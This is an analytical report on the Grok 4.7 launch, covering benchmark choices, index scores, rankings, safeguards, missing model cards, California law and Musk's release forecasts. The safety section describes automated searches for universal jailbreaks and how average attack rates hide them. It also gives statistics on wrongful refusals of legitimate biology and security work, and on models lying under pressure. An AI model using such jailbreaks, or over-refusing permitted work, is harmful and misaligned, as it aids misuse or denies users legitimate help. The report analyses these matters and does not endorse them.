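Coding scores also depend on the harness, the coding tool in which the model runs, so Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index tests each model together with a particular tool. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.5 a score of 76 in SpaceXAI's Grok Build, level with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and just below Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. SpaceXAI's launch table for Grok 4.7 doesn't list the harness for any of the scores.

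#### The models and tests that SpaceXAI left out

The table's main omission is GPT-6 Astra. It was on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard by 4 September, more than two weeks before Grok 4.7 came out, but SpaceXAI used the older GPT-5.6 Sol to represent OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra appears on the launch page only in the charts for GDPval, AA-Briefcase and EEBench.

Grok 4.7 beat GPT-6 Astra on at least GDPval, where it led by 153 points, and AA-Briefcase. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis found GPT-6 Astra about 85 points better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which would put it near 1,570 on the scale in SpaceXAI's table, compared with 1,657 for Grok 4.7. These were good results against a very strong model, but they were probably among the best SpaceXAI could have picked, given how far ahead GPT-6 Astra was on a broader set of tests.

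SpaceXAI had also changed the tests since August. The table for Grok 4.6 began with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and included APEX-Agents, APEX-SWE and FrontierCode, a coding test from the company Cognition. The table for Grok 4.7 omitted all four and added EEBench and HealthBench Professional. SpaceXAI may have had innocent reasons for the changes, such as Artificial Analysis revising its index every few weeks, or old tests no longer being informative once every good model does well on them. But if Grok 4.7 had done worse than Grok 4.6 on one of the missing tests, readers could not have learned this from the launch page.

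### What Artificial Analysis measured

The Intelligence Index is a good check on the launch table because one company runs all the tests under the same conditions. Version 5 combines nine tests, only two of which, AA-Briefcase and Terminal-Bench, are in SpaceXAI's table.

In Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* around the beginning of November, Grok 4.7 scored 35 at high effort, 34 at xhigh and 31 at low. Grok 4.6 scored 31 at xhigh, 3 points below Grok 4.7 at the same setting. The one-point difference between Grok 4.7's high and xhigh scores is probably noise, but it suggests that customers gain very little from the most expensive setting on this mix of tasks.

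At low effort, Grok 4.7 matched Grok 4.6 at xhigh and cost 38% less per task, so Musk's promise of better token efficiency may hold for customers who turn the effort down.

Readers can recalculate Grok 4.6's result from the published scores and weights. The firm first converts the AA-Briefcase rating to a fraction by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so 1,538 becomes 51.9%.

| Test | What the model does | Grok 4.6, xhigh | Weight | Points |
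|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | office projects | 51.9% | 15% | 7.8 |
| AutomationBench-AA | routine work across business apps | 67.0% | 5% | 3.4 |
| GDP.pdf | questions about long documents | 17.2% | 5% | 0.9 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to open-source software | 19.8% | 15% | 3.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line jobs | 17.2% | 10% | 1.7 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific work at the command line | 2.9% | 15% | 0.4 |
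| CritPt | physics problems | 40.0% | 10% | 4.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | factual questions | 46.2% | 10% | 4.6 |
| AA-Omniscience, not guessing | the same questions | 60.3% | 5% | 3.0 |
| HLE-Diamond | very hard academic questions | 21.5% | 10% | 2.2 |
| Sum | | | | 30.9 |

Using the scores in SpaceXAI's launch table, AA-Briefcase would contribute 8.7 points to Grok 4.7's total and Terminal-Bench would contribute 3.8. The gains on these two tests alone would raise the total from 30.9 to 33.9, and Grok 4.7 actually scored 34 at xhigh. The other seven tests, which carry three quarters of the weight, therefore seem to have added almost nothing to the improvement. Allowing for rounding, their combined effect was between −0.4 and +0.6 points.

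This is an estimate, because it uses SpaceXAI's Terminal-Bench score in Artificial Analysis' formula. If Artificial Analysis measured 33% instead of 38%, the other tests contributed half a point more. Even so, Grok 4.7 seems to have improved a lot at long jobs with tools and files and very little at most other things in the index, which fits the emphasis on many-hour tasks in its training.

The same method helps explain why the launch table made Grok 4.7 look so good. At their top settings, Fable 5.1 scored 49 on the index and Grok 4.7 scored 34. AA-Briefcase and Terminal-Bench account for only about 2 points of that 15-point gap. The other 13 come from the seven tests that SpaceXAI didn't show, where Fable 5.1 must have scored about 17 percentage points higher on average.

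The launch table omitted benchmarks such as GDP.pdf, which has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents. An answer counts only if it meets every one of about 13 criteria. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 28.2% and Fable 5.1 26.2%. Grok 4.6 later scored 17.2%.

### Whether Grok 4.7 got worse at anything

Cost per task, which Digital Matters put in its headline, was the clearest exception to Musk's claim that Grok 4.7 was "better than 4.6 in every way". The available quality scores all improved, but they cover a limited range of abilities. The seven other tests in the index could all have stayed almost flat, or a few could have risen while others fell.

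Grok 4.7 may plausibly have been worse at admitting that it didn't know something. Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper, *AA-Omniscience*. The test was introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics and an overall score from −100 to 100. A right answer raises the score, a wrong one lowers it by the same amount, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. A model that answers half the questions correctly and guesses wrong on the other half gets zero, but it would get 50 if it declined the questions it didn't know.

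The Intelligence Index uses 3,000 questions and separately measures how many the model answers correctly and how often it declines when it can't give the right answer. Out of every 100 questions, Grok 4.6 answered about 46 correctly and 21 wrongly, and declined 32. That would be a score of about 25 on the original scale.

A larger base model should know more facts, which raises accuracy, but it could also become more confident about facts it has wrong. That overconfidence would barely affect its index score. If Grok 4.7 guessed on 50% of the questions it couldn't answer, up from Grok 4.6's 40%, its score would fall by only half a point, and a 5-point rise in accuracy would offset the loss. The half-point drop would greatly understate how much the extra guessing matters to a user who relies on the model for facts.

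Newer models sometimes do worse than their predecessors on particular tasks. On Harvey's legal test, Fable 5 scored 11.3% in SpaceXAI's August table and Fable 5.1 scored 6.7% in September, although Fable 5.1 was the stronger model on most other tests. No such drop has appeared in Grok 4.7's quality scores, but seven tests chosen by the developer aren't enough to rule one out.

### Rank in September and by December

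When Grok 4.6 came out in August, it scored 61 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis wrote that the result brought SpaceXAI back to the frontier. Musk predicted the same week that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026).

By 4 September, SpaceXAI was fourth among AI developers, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. After Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September, SpaceXAI was probably third or fourth. On version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis introduced later, GPT-6 Astra scored 57, Fable 5.1 scored 50 and Grok 4.7 scored 35, each at its best setting. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max scored 34. Meta's best September model has no score on that version, so it is unclear whether it ranked above Grok 4.7.

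Other companies then released stronger models in quick succession. In Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* from late November, 16 models scored higher than Grok 4.7. The table gives each model's best score on version 5, and small revisions to that version have moved some scores by a point.

| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
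| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 |
| Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 43 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 35 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 35 |
| Grok 4.6 | SpaceXAI | 31 |

Six companies had a better model than SpaceXAI at that point, and Tencent had caught up with it. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, scored one point higher than Grok 4.7 and cost a fraction as much per task.

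Grok went from 2 points behind the leader in August to 30 points behind in late November. Most of that gap existed when Grok 4.7 came out, since GPT-6 Astra was already available and was 22 points ahead on the same scale. Newer models added the other 8 points.

The harder tests in version 5 made much of that gap visible. On the old Terminal-Bench 2.1, Grok 4.6's 88.4% was in line with the leading models because the tasks had become easy for all of them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 57.9% and Grok 4.6 about 20%. The scores don't suggest that SpaceXAI tuned its models to public tests, which Artificial Analysis tries to prevent by keeping some of its questions secret. Apart from its rate of not guessing, Grok 4.6's two best results after the conversion to percentages were on AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA, which both use private tasks.

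How much the ranking matters depends on the work. Grok 4.7 was within 21 Elo points of Fable 5.1 on long office projects, and it did nearly three times as well on Harvey's legal test, so a company with a lot of such work had good reason to try it in September. Grok 4.6 solved only 2.9% of the scientific tasks at the command line, so a customer with that kind of work would have needed to see a very large improvement before trying Grok 4.7.

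## Safeguards and safety testing at release

Musk's two posts, as the press quoted them, didn't mention safety, but the launch page covered it in two short paragraphs. SpaceXAI wrote there that Grok 4.7 had "an entirely new safeguard stack" and was the strongest model it had tested on refusals and jailbreak resistance. A jailbreak is a way of presenting a forbidden request so that the model answers it.

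SpaceXAI cited two test results to support this. Grok 4.7 scored 62.4% (higher is better) on a biosafety benchmark from LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, and let through 3.3% of risky prompts on HackerBench v0.3, a cybersecurity test.

SpaceXAI didn't explain what was new in the safeguards. Grok 4.6 already had training to refuse, standing instructions, filters that check a request before it reaches the model, and monitoring of accounts for suspicious patterns. According to the Grok 4.6 model card, only some products had the filters, so a safety test score from one product may not apply to another.

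### Why stricter safeguards have a cost

Much knowledge in biology and computer security is dual-use, meaning that it helps both legitimate users and attackers. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw may ask the same question as a criminal who wants to exploit it. Safeguards can't always separate the two, and stricter ones usually block more honest users by mistake.

Wrongful refusals add up because legitimate requests far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 security requests are malicious. A safeguard that stops 97 of them and wrongly refuses 1% of the others blocks 999 legitimate requests. If it refuses only 0.1% of the others, it blocks about 100. For a company choosing a coding model, that difference may matter more than whether the safeguard stops 97 or 95 malicious requests. SpaceXAI says only that Grok 4.7 "rarely" blocks legitimate security work, which could describe either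 rate.

SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), a post about Grok 4.6, calls refusing useful biological work a risk "equally serious" to aiding misuse. That is debatable. A researcher who is refused can often use another tool, while the harm from a released pathogen may be irreversible. But wrongful refusals are much more frequent and can delay work such as tracking outbreaks.

Giving trusted users more access is one way to ease the trade-off. SpaceXAI has started doing this with Grok 4.7, inviting selected security companies to use the model's attack capabilities for defensive research.

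### What 62.4% on LatchBio's benchmark means

SpaceXAI doesn't name the benchmark on the launch page, but it is almost certainly BioSecBench-Refusal, on which the company had reported a similar score for Grok 4.6. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that 14 experts wrote the benchmark's 107 tasks. A model should complete the 61 routine analyses, which are adapted from published research, and refuse the 46 "red-team" tasks, which are fictional projects that look like ordinary research but conceal a biological hazard.

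SpaceXAI describes the score as a weighted harmonic mean of two rates. Without the weights, the formula is

score = 2 × R × C ÷ (R + C)

where R is the share of red-team tasks the model refuses and C is the share of routine tasks it completes. The lower rate pulls the score down, so a model that refuses everything gets zero, and so does one that refuses nothing. In LatchBio's first round of tests, the highest refusal rates were 62% on red-team tasks and 74% on routine ones. A model with both of those rates would score only 37%.

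Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, for an average score of 62.1%. This was the best result so far, and no other model scored above 50% on both. Grok 4.6 still failed to refuse about two in five concealed hazards.

Grok 4.7's score is 0.3 points higher than Grok 4.6's, while a single red-team task changes the refusal rate by 2.2 percentage points. The method of averaging could also account for the gain, since LatchBio calls the score a weighted sum and averaging Grok 4.6's two rates in proportion to the number of tasks gives exactly 62.4%. The entirely new stack made no measurable difference to the overall score on this benchmark.

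The balance between the two rates may still have changed. A model that refused 75% of the red-team tasks and completed 53% of the routine ones would also score about 62%, but it would frustrate biologists much more. SpaceXAI hasn't published the two rates for Grok 4.7 or said whether LatchBio ran the test.

#### LatchBio's assessment of Grok 4.6

LatchBio's assessment of Grok 4.6, published on 1 September, is the most detailed outside safety test of either model. LatchBio ran the model in several harnesses and examined how often it refused and why.

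In the earlier tests, most refusals came from filters, which seemed to react to alarming words. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused 4%. Models that refused more red-team tasks also refused more routine ones (correlation 0.91), so the filters were poor at distinguishing the two.

Nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model's own reasoning. It inspected the attached files and often detected when they didn't fit the stated purpose. LatchBio also found that the version then in service did significantly better than the versions it had tested earlier, so a safety score can go out of date even if the model's name doesn't change.

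A model that relies on reasoning to spot concealed hazards may catch fewer of them at low effort settings, where it reasons less. LatchBio generally ran models at their highest effort setting, and neither company has published scores at lower settings.

SpaceXAI welcomed the findings the same day in a post titled *Biosecurity at the frontier* and promised more outside testing. The post did not discuss the 41% of red-team tasks that Grok 4.6 failed to refuse.

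### What 3.3% on HackerBench means

SpaceXAI built HackerBench itself. The test includes harmful and borderline requests that a model should refuse, as well as harmless security tasks that it should complete. Grok 4.7 went along with 3.3% of the risky requests.

On version 0.2, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of such requests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with 22.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7%. Grok 4.7's rate was about half of Grok 4.6's, but it was measured on a newer version of the test, which may contain different requests. SpaceXAI corrected Grok 4.6's results on HackerBench and three other tests five days after that model's release.

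The comparison with rivals is also weak because SpaceXAI decides which borderline requests a model should refuse, and other companies may deliberately allow some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.7% could reflect weak safeguards, a more permissive policy or both. SpaceXAI also uses the test to adjust its own safeguards, which gives Grok an advantage.

The harmless tasks on version 0.2 were probably too easy to be a useful test. Four of the five models, including Grok 4.6, refused none of them, and GPT-5.5 refused 1.1%. Grok 4.6's result is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a difficult but legitimate request.

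### Why average scores can hide a weak safeguard

In July, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 and three other models with software that automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and tried them in several hundred thousand prompts (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. They then estimated what it would cost an attacker to find one with the same software.

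Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost less than $300. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

Yet in SpaceXAI's own tests, only 0.73% of standard jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.5. Both results can be correct, because SpaceXAI measured the average success rate of a set of attacks, while FAR.AI searched for the best attack. If only one attack in a thousand works reliably, the average success rate is low, but an attacker with automated software can find that attack and reuse it.

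FAR.AI's result doesn't carry over to Grok 4.7, which has new safeguards, but it does show what evidence is missing. SpaceXAI gave no number for its claim about jailbreak resistance, and even a very low average attack success rate wouldn't show how hard it is to find an attack that works. Neither the Grok 4.6 model card nor the Grok 4.7 launch page mentions FAR.AI's finding.

An independent safety figure for Grok 4.7 will most likely come from one of two projects that test many models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models higher for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

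### The missing model card

A model card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, limits and test results. xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models. It published Grok 4.6's card on the day of release, but it did not link to one on Grok 4.7's launch page and does not appear to have published one since.

xAI had also launched Grok 4 without a model card, and Nolan (2025) criticized it for this in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The company published one the following month.

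The Grok 4.6 card gives an idea of what is missing. The table shows how often each model failed some of the safety tests, so lower numbers are better.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Harmful requests in six languages | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Self-harm conversations | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Lying under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |
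| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.01% | 0.04% |

All the rates are low, but four of the six got worse. Of the two jailbreak tests, one improved and the other worsened. Grok 4.7 could likewise be the strongest model overall and still have gotten worse on some of these tests, and only a model card would show whether it had.

SpaceXAI also tested Grok 4.6 with its safeguards switched off. It scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can help with laboratory problems, and reproduced 79.7% of the software flaws in the CyberGym test. These results matter because safeguards sometimes fail. Grok 4.7 has a larger base model and did better on most of the work SpaceXAI tested, so its dangerous abilities may have grown too, but the company has not published these measurements for it.

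Even the Grok 4.6 card, from August, lacks sections on loss of control (people losing the ability to direct a model or shut it down) and harmful manipulation, both of which xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) had included in April. The August card's tests of lying and of agreeing with users bear on loss of control, but they are question-and-answer tests and reveal little about how an agent behaves during hours of unsupervised work. That gap is more serious for Grok 4.7, which SpaceXAI trained for such work.

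### Which thresholds applied

SpaceXAI's current safety policy is xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June. It covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The company promises to release a model only if it judges these risks acceptable.

The framework gives no numbers for its thresholds and risk tiers. SpaceXAI says in the model card that Grok 4.6 was below the thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but outsiders cannot check this or work out how close Grok 4.7 came to them. In the 2025 study that introduced the virology test, expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities. SpaceXAI may have used a different format, but the card does not adequately explain why a model that scores 67% still counts as posing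 limited risk.

SpaceXAI commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year, but says only that it "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model. It promises to document the results, but this does not commit it to publishing them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI disclosed more about its models that summer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, states that the company was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and that none had reached that level in AI self-improvement. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT a month later, it published another card, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). SpaceXAI had a better reason to publish a new card for Grok 4.7 than most updates provide, because the step from Grok 4.6 involved a new base model and new safeguards.

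SpaceXAI proudly describes how an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours speeding up the software that runs it. The model tried 297 changes, three of which went into service. OpenAI treats the ability to improve AI systems as a risk with its own threshold, but SpaceXAI's framework doesn't list that ability among its four main risks.

Anthropic also publishes system cards, and SpaceXAI used such cards as a source for rivals' CyberGym scores, including Claude Opus 4.8's. SpaceXAI has not published a comparable document for Grok 4.7.

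### What California law required

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new one. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the basic contents, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and describe the role of outside evaluators. The developer can put all of this in a model card.

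The launch page alone would not satisfy the law, because it gives a release date and intended uses but no summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment. SpaceXAI could have published the rest somewhere less prominent, so the lack of a known model card doesn't prove that it broke the law.

This duty may not even have applied to Grok 4.7. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting reinforcement learning and other later training. Even the higher of the rough estimates for Grok 4.7's pretraining is about a quarter of that, so the later stages would have needed at least three times as much computing as pretraining to reach the threshold. A long run on many-hour tasks could use that much, but only SpaceXAI knows the total. The company calls its Grok models frontier models and wrote in the previous version of its framework, xAI (2025), that the document complied with the California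 law, so it may well consider Grok 4.7 covered.

SB 53 also doesn't set a minimum level of safety. As Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, each company chooses its own standards and methods, and the law then requires it to follow them. SpaceXAI's framework has no numerical thresholds and leaves much of the testing to the company's judgement, so the state would have difficulty showing that a particular release had violated the framework.

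## Musk's forecasts for Grok and how they turned out

Musk's ten-day promise for Grok 4.7 was one of many release dates he has announced for Grok models since 2024, sometimes several for the same model. The dates were consistently too early. He also predicted how the models would compare with their rivals, often boldly at first, and scaled those predictions back as the release approached.

### Promised and actual release dates

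The table starts with the promises Musk made at the shortest notice. For the two models that SpaceXAI has not released, the last column counts up to 7 December 2026.

| Model | Promise made | Notice | Promised for | Released | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 28 July 2026 | 10 days | about 7 August | 12 August | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 2 September 2026 | 10 days | 12 September | 21 September | 9 |
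| Grok 4.8 | mid-November 2026 | 1–2 weeks | late November | not yet | about 7 so far |
| Grok 4.5 | 25 May 2026 | 2–3 weeks | 8–15 June | 8 July | 23–30 |
| Grok 4.7 | mid-August 2026 | 3–4 weeks | about 4–11 September | 21 September | about 10–17 |
| Grok 4.7 | 24 July 2026 | 4 weeks | about 21 August | 21 September | 31 |
| Grok 4.5 | April 2026 | about 6 weeks | late May | 8 July | about 40 |
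| Grok 5 | November 2025 | 4–5 months | end of March 2026 | not yet | 251 so far |
| Grok 3 | July 2024 | 5–6 months | end of 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 48 |

*xAI's next-gen Grok model didn't arrive on time, adding to a trend* (2025), a TechCrunch article copied on steamdeveloper.pages.dev, quotes the Grok 3 promise. Musk had also hedged that date with "if we're lucky". *Elon Musk’s AI company, xAI, releases its latest flagship model, Grok 3*, Kowatek's copy of another TechCrunch article, covers the release. The April date for Grok 4.5 comes from a roadmap in ITPUB's *Musk Claims Grok 5 Is AGI as xAI Unveils Two Trillion‑Parameter Models*. The May date comes from BASENOR's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026), which uses the model's earlier name.

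Musk missed the two release dates he gave ten days ahead by five and nine days. He missed those he gave two to six weeks ahead by ten days to about six weeks, and the Grok 5 date has now slipped by more than eight months. One would expect larger misses from earlier forecasts, because every stage can still go wrong months ahead, whereas ten days before a release the model exists and mostly needs final training and testing.

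Relative to the length of the wait, though, the short promises were no more accurate. Grok 4.6 took 15 days instead of ten, 1.5 times as long as promised, and Grok 4.7 took 1.9 times as long. Grok 3, promised much further in advance, took only about 1.3 times as long. Measured against the latest date each promise allowed, the released models took roughly 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as promised.

Musk's revised dates also slipped. When the ten days for Grok 4.7 ran out, he blamed a length penalty and asked for a few more days, as 凤凰网 reported; the model took another nine days.

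The April roadmap also included a Grok 4.4 with 1 trillion parameters, due in early May. By 1 May, the model was expected later that month, according to MindStudio's *xAI's Grok Roadmap* (2026). It apparently never came out, and in late June the much smaller v8-small was still handling Grok's traffic on X.

That month, IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported that Musk had promised new models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.7 in September had new base models. Grok 4.6 in August appears to have reused one, and SpaceXAI released no new flagship text model in October or November. Musk therefore appears to have kept the promise in two of the five months from July to November.

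Grok 4.20 is missing from the table because its release date is uncertain. In November 2025, Musk wrote that it "might be ready by Christmas", as AI CERTs reported. *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.20 release in 3-4 weeks* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that by 8 December he was saying "3 or 4 weeks", which moved the date to between 29 December and 5 January. xAI's model card for Grok 4.20 dates from April 2026, but users may have had a beta before then.

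Musk's record looks worse partly because he gives dates publicly. A company that doesn't can fall months behind its own plan without outsiders knowing. AI CERTs noted that competitors rarely announce precise timelines, and the TechCrunch article presented Grok 3 as the latest of several flagship models from different companies to miss their launch windows.

VOI's *XAI Failed To Launch AI Grok 3 Model On Time* suggested that Musk treats his promises as goals. That fits the record well. People usually set goals assuming that every step will go to plan, which is unlikely when there are many steps. If a release depends on five steps and each has an 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five will is only about one in three.

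### Predictions of quality

In September 2025, Musk wrote that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". He withdrew the claim ten months later, after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026), a Washington Examiner story republished by ChinaTechNews, quotes him calling Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI".

Five weeks after that, Musk predicted that SpaceXAI would take the lead. On 13 August the AI company Cognition posted that Grok 4.6 had overtaken GPT-5.6 Sol and trailed only Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. 凤凰网 reports that Musk reposted this and added that Grok 4.7 would exceed all models. According to The Standard, he qualified this by saying that Anthropic might soon release better models. He also said he would be surprised if any model beat Grok 4.7 at real-world engineering.

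Grok 4.7 did not outperform all the models already available in August. In SpaceXAI's launch table, GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead on clinical reasoning and slightly ahead on DeepSWE.

The engineering prediction was more accurate. Grok 4.7 beat Fable 5.1 on electrical engineering, the test closest to a rocket company's work, but scored lower on CursorBench and much lower on Terminal-Bench. Fable 5.1 was the kind of new Anthropic model Musk had warned about, so his hedge was sensible.

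Musk had lowered his estimate of Grok 4.7 before its release. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reports that on 14 September he put it about level with Opus 5.0 and below version 5.1. He also said its multimodal performance (its handling of images and other non-text material) still needed fixing. A month earlier, Grok 4.7 was supposed to exceed several models, including Opus 5.

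Musk's September estimate was probably close. Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by two points on the August version of the Intelligence Index, and Grok 4.7 later beat Grok 4.6 by three points on a newer version. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but it is plausible that Grok 4.7 roughly matched Opus 5.

After the release, Musk told China Media Group that Grok trailed Anthropic's strongest model, according to PCWPlus' *Elon Musk elismerte, hogy a Grok évekkel le van maradva az Anthropictól*.

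Musk also shifted his prediction of when Grok would lead to later models. In August he said Grok 4.7 would beat everything. In September he thought Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra or Fable, and Grok 5 might surpass everything. On 10 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), he said that Grok 4.8 would fall short of Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. He expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5, perhaps in two or three months.

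Musk's remark about Grok 4.8 is more credible than his remark about Grok 5. He had a strong commercial reason to praise a model he was about to sell, but he could already see its test results. Grok 5 was unfinished, so he was predicting how it would turn out. Passing Opus 5.5 in early 2027 might not put SpaceXAI in the lead, because Anthropic will probably have released something better by then.

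### Why Grok 4.8 is late

Grok 4.8 is larger again, at 2.5 trillion parameters. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) reports that Musk said on 14 September the model would finish training that week and start RL. On 10 November, he said it had entered RL. If it had only just done so, RL started about seven weeks late.

EconoTimes reported that Musk cited a software rewrite as one reason for the longer development. SpaceXAI had replaced JAX and SGLang with its own systems in C and C++. JAX is Google's library for numerical computing, which translates mathematics written in Python into instructions for the chips. SGLang is an open-source program for running trained language models.

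RL needs both kinds of software. A program like SGLang runs the model while it attempts tasks, and one like JAX does the calculations that adjust the parameters. The system then copies the new parameters back to the chips that run the model, and the cycle repeats.

General-purpose tools have to suit many companies and many kinds of chip, but SpaceXAI can tune its code to its own data centre, for example by controlling exactly when data moves between chips. If that made training 10% faster on 200,000 chips, it would be like adding 20,000 chips.

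The drawback is that engineers have to rebuild and test what the old tools did for them. JAX, for example, automatically works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the result. A mistake in a replacement may make the model learn slightly worse without causing a crash. The two halves of the system also have to compute nearly the same probability for each token, or RL will adjust the model using slightly wrong numbers.

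According to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), Musk said in December that the rewrite took six to eight months and involved engineers who had worked on software for Starlink and Starship. It must therefore have started by about June, months before Musk said in September that RL was days away, so he should have been able to allow for it. The length penalty that delayed Grok 4.7, by contrast, seems to have come as a surprise.

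SpaceXAI also extensively revised the SFT data, which can delay all the later stages because RL starts from the model that SFT produces. If the new examples aren't ready, RL has to wait or start from a weaker model.

Musk said on 10 November that the model's scores were rising during reinforcement learning, but that he was not impressed by its current state. He promised limited access for users of Grok Bot that week. *Grok 4.8* (Schock, 2026) reports that in mid-November he spoke of one to two more weeks of refinement after this soft launch. That period had passed by 6 December without a general release.

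At the end of November, Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) noted that the model still had no public price, benchmark results or release date. 新智元 reported on 7 December that several versions were in beta testing. A rumour that Grok 4.8 will come out on 9 December is based on a pale "9" in a teaser image, and Schock rightly treats it as speculation.

Grok 4.5 is a rough guide to when Grok 4.8 might arrive. On 25 May, Musk expected Grok 4.5's RL to start within days, and SpaceXAI released the model on 8 July, about six weeks later. The same interval from 10 November would put Grok 4.8's release around 22 December. It could come earlier if its RL began before Musk mentioned it, or later if the new software causes more trouble.

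### Grok 5

At an investment conference in November 2025, Musk said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters and be the smartest AI in the world by a wide margin on every measure. SpaceXAI planned at the time to release it in the first quarter of 2026. By August the target was the end of 2026, according to CometAPI. The remark about two or three months, made on 10 November, would put the release in January or February 2027.

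Grok 5's size is also uncertain. In April, Musk said SpaceXAI was training seven models at its Colossus II data centre, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. 新智元 notes that he didn't say which would become Grok 5. In August, he said he planned to train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years.

Musk's most ambitious claim is that Grok 5 will be artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. In November 2025 he put the chance at about 10%. ITPUB reported that he posted "Grok 5 is AGI" in April 2026. In September, when a user asked how close Grok 4.8 would be to AGI, he replied that Grok 5 would be AGI. SpaceXAI had published no results for Grok 5 that could justify this growing confidence. Since there is no agreed test for AGI, the prediction will be much harder to check than a release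 date.

### How much the record can support

All six models in the table came out later than Musk forecast. If each had been equally likely to come out early or late, the chance of all six being late would be 1 in 64. That is good evidence that Musk's dates are too optimistic, even with so few cases.

It is much weaker evidence of how late the next model will be. Only four of the six have come out, three of them within eleven weeks and from the same team. A single problem can make all three promises for Grok 4.7 wrong, so they are not independent. Missed dates also attract more press coverage than kept ones, and the table leaves out models such as Grok 4, 4.1 and 4.3, some of which may have arrived on time.

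With those limits in mind, a reader could adjust Musk's forecasts by multiplying the promised wait by about 1.3 to 2.1, the range for the released models. For Grok 5, three months from 10 November would become four to six, putting its release between about March and May 2027. Even that may be too early, since Grok 5 has already taken 2.8 times as long as the November 2025 plan allowed.

Musk's short-notice dates are still useful. He was nearly right about Grok 4.6, and both Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 were available within two weeks of the last firm date he gave for each. Someone planning a project around a date he gave months ahead would have needed a fallback.
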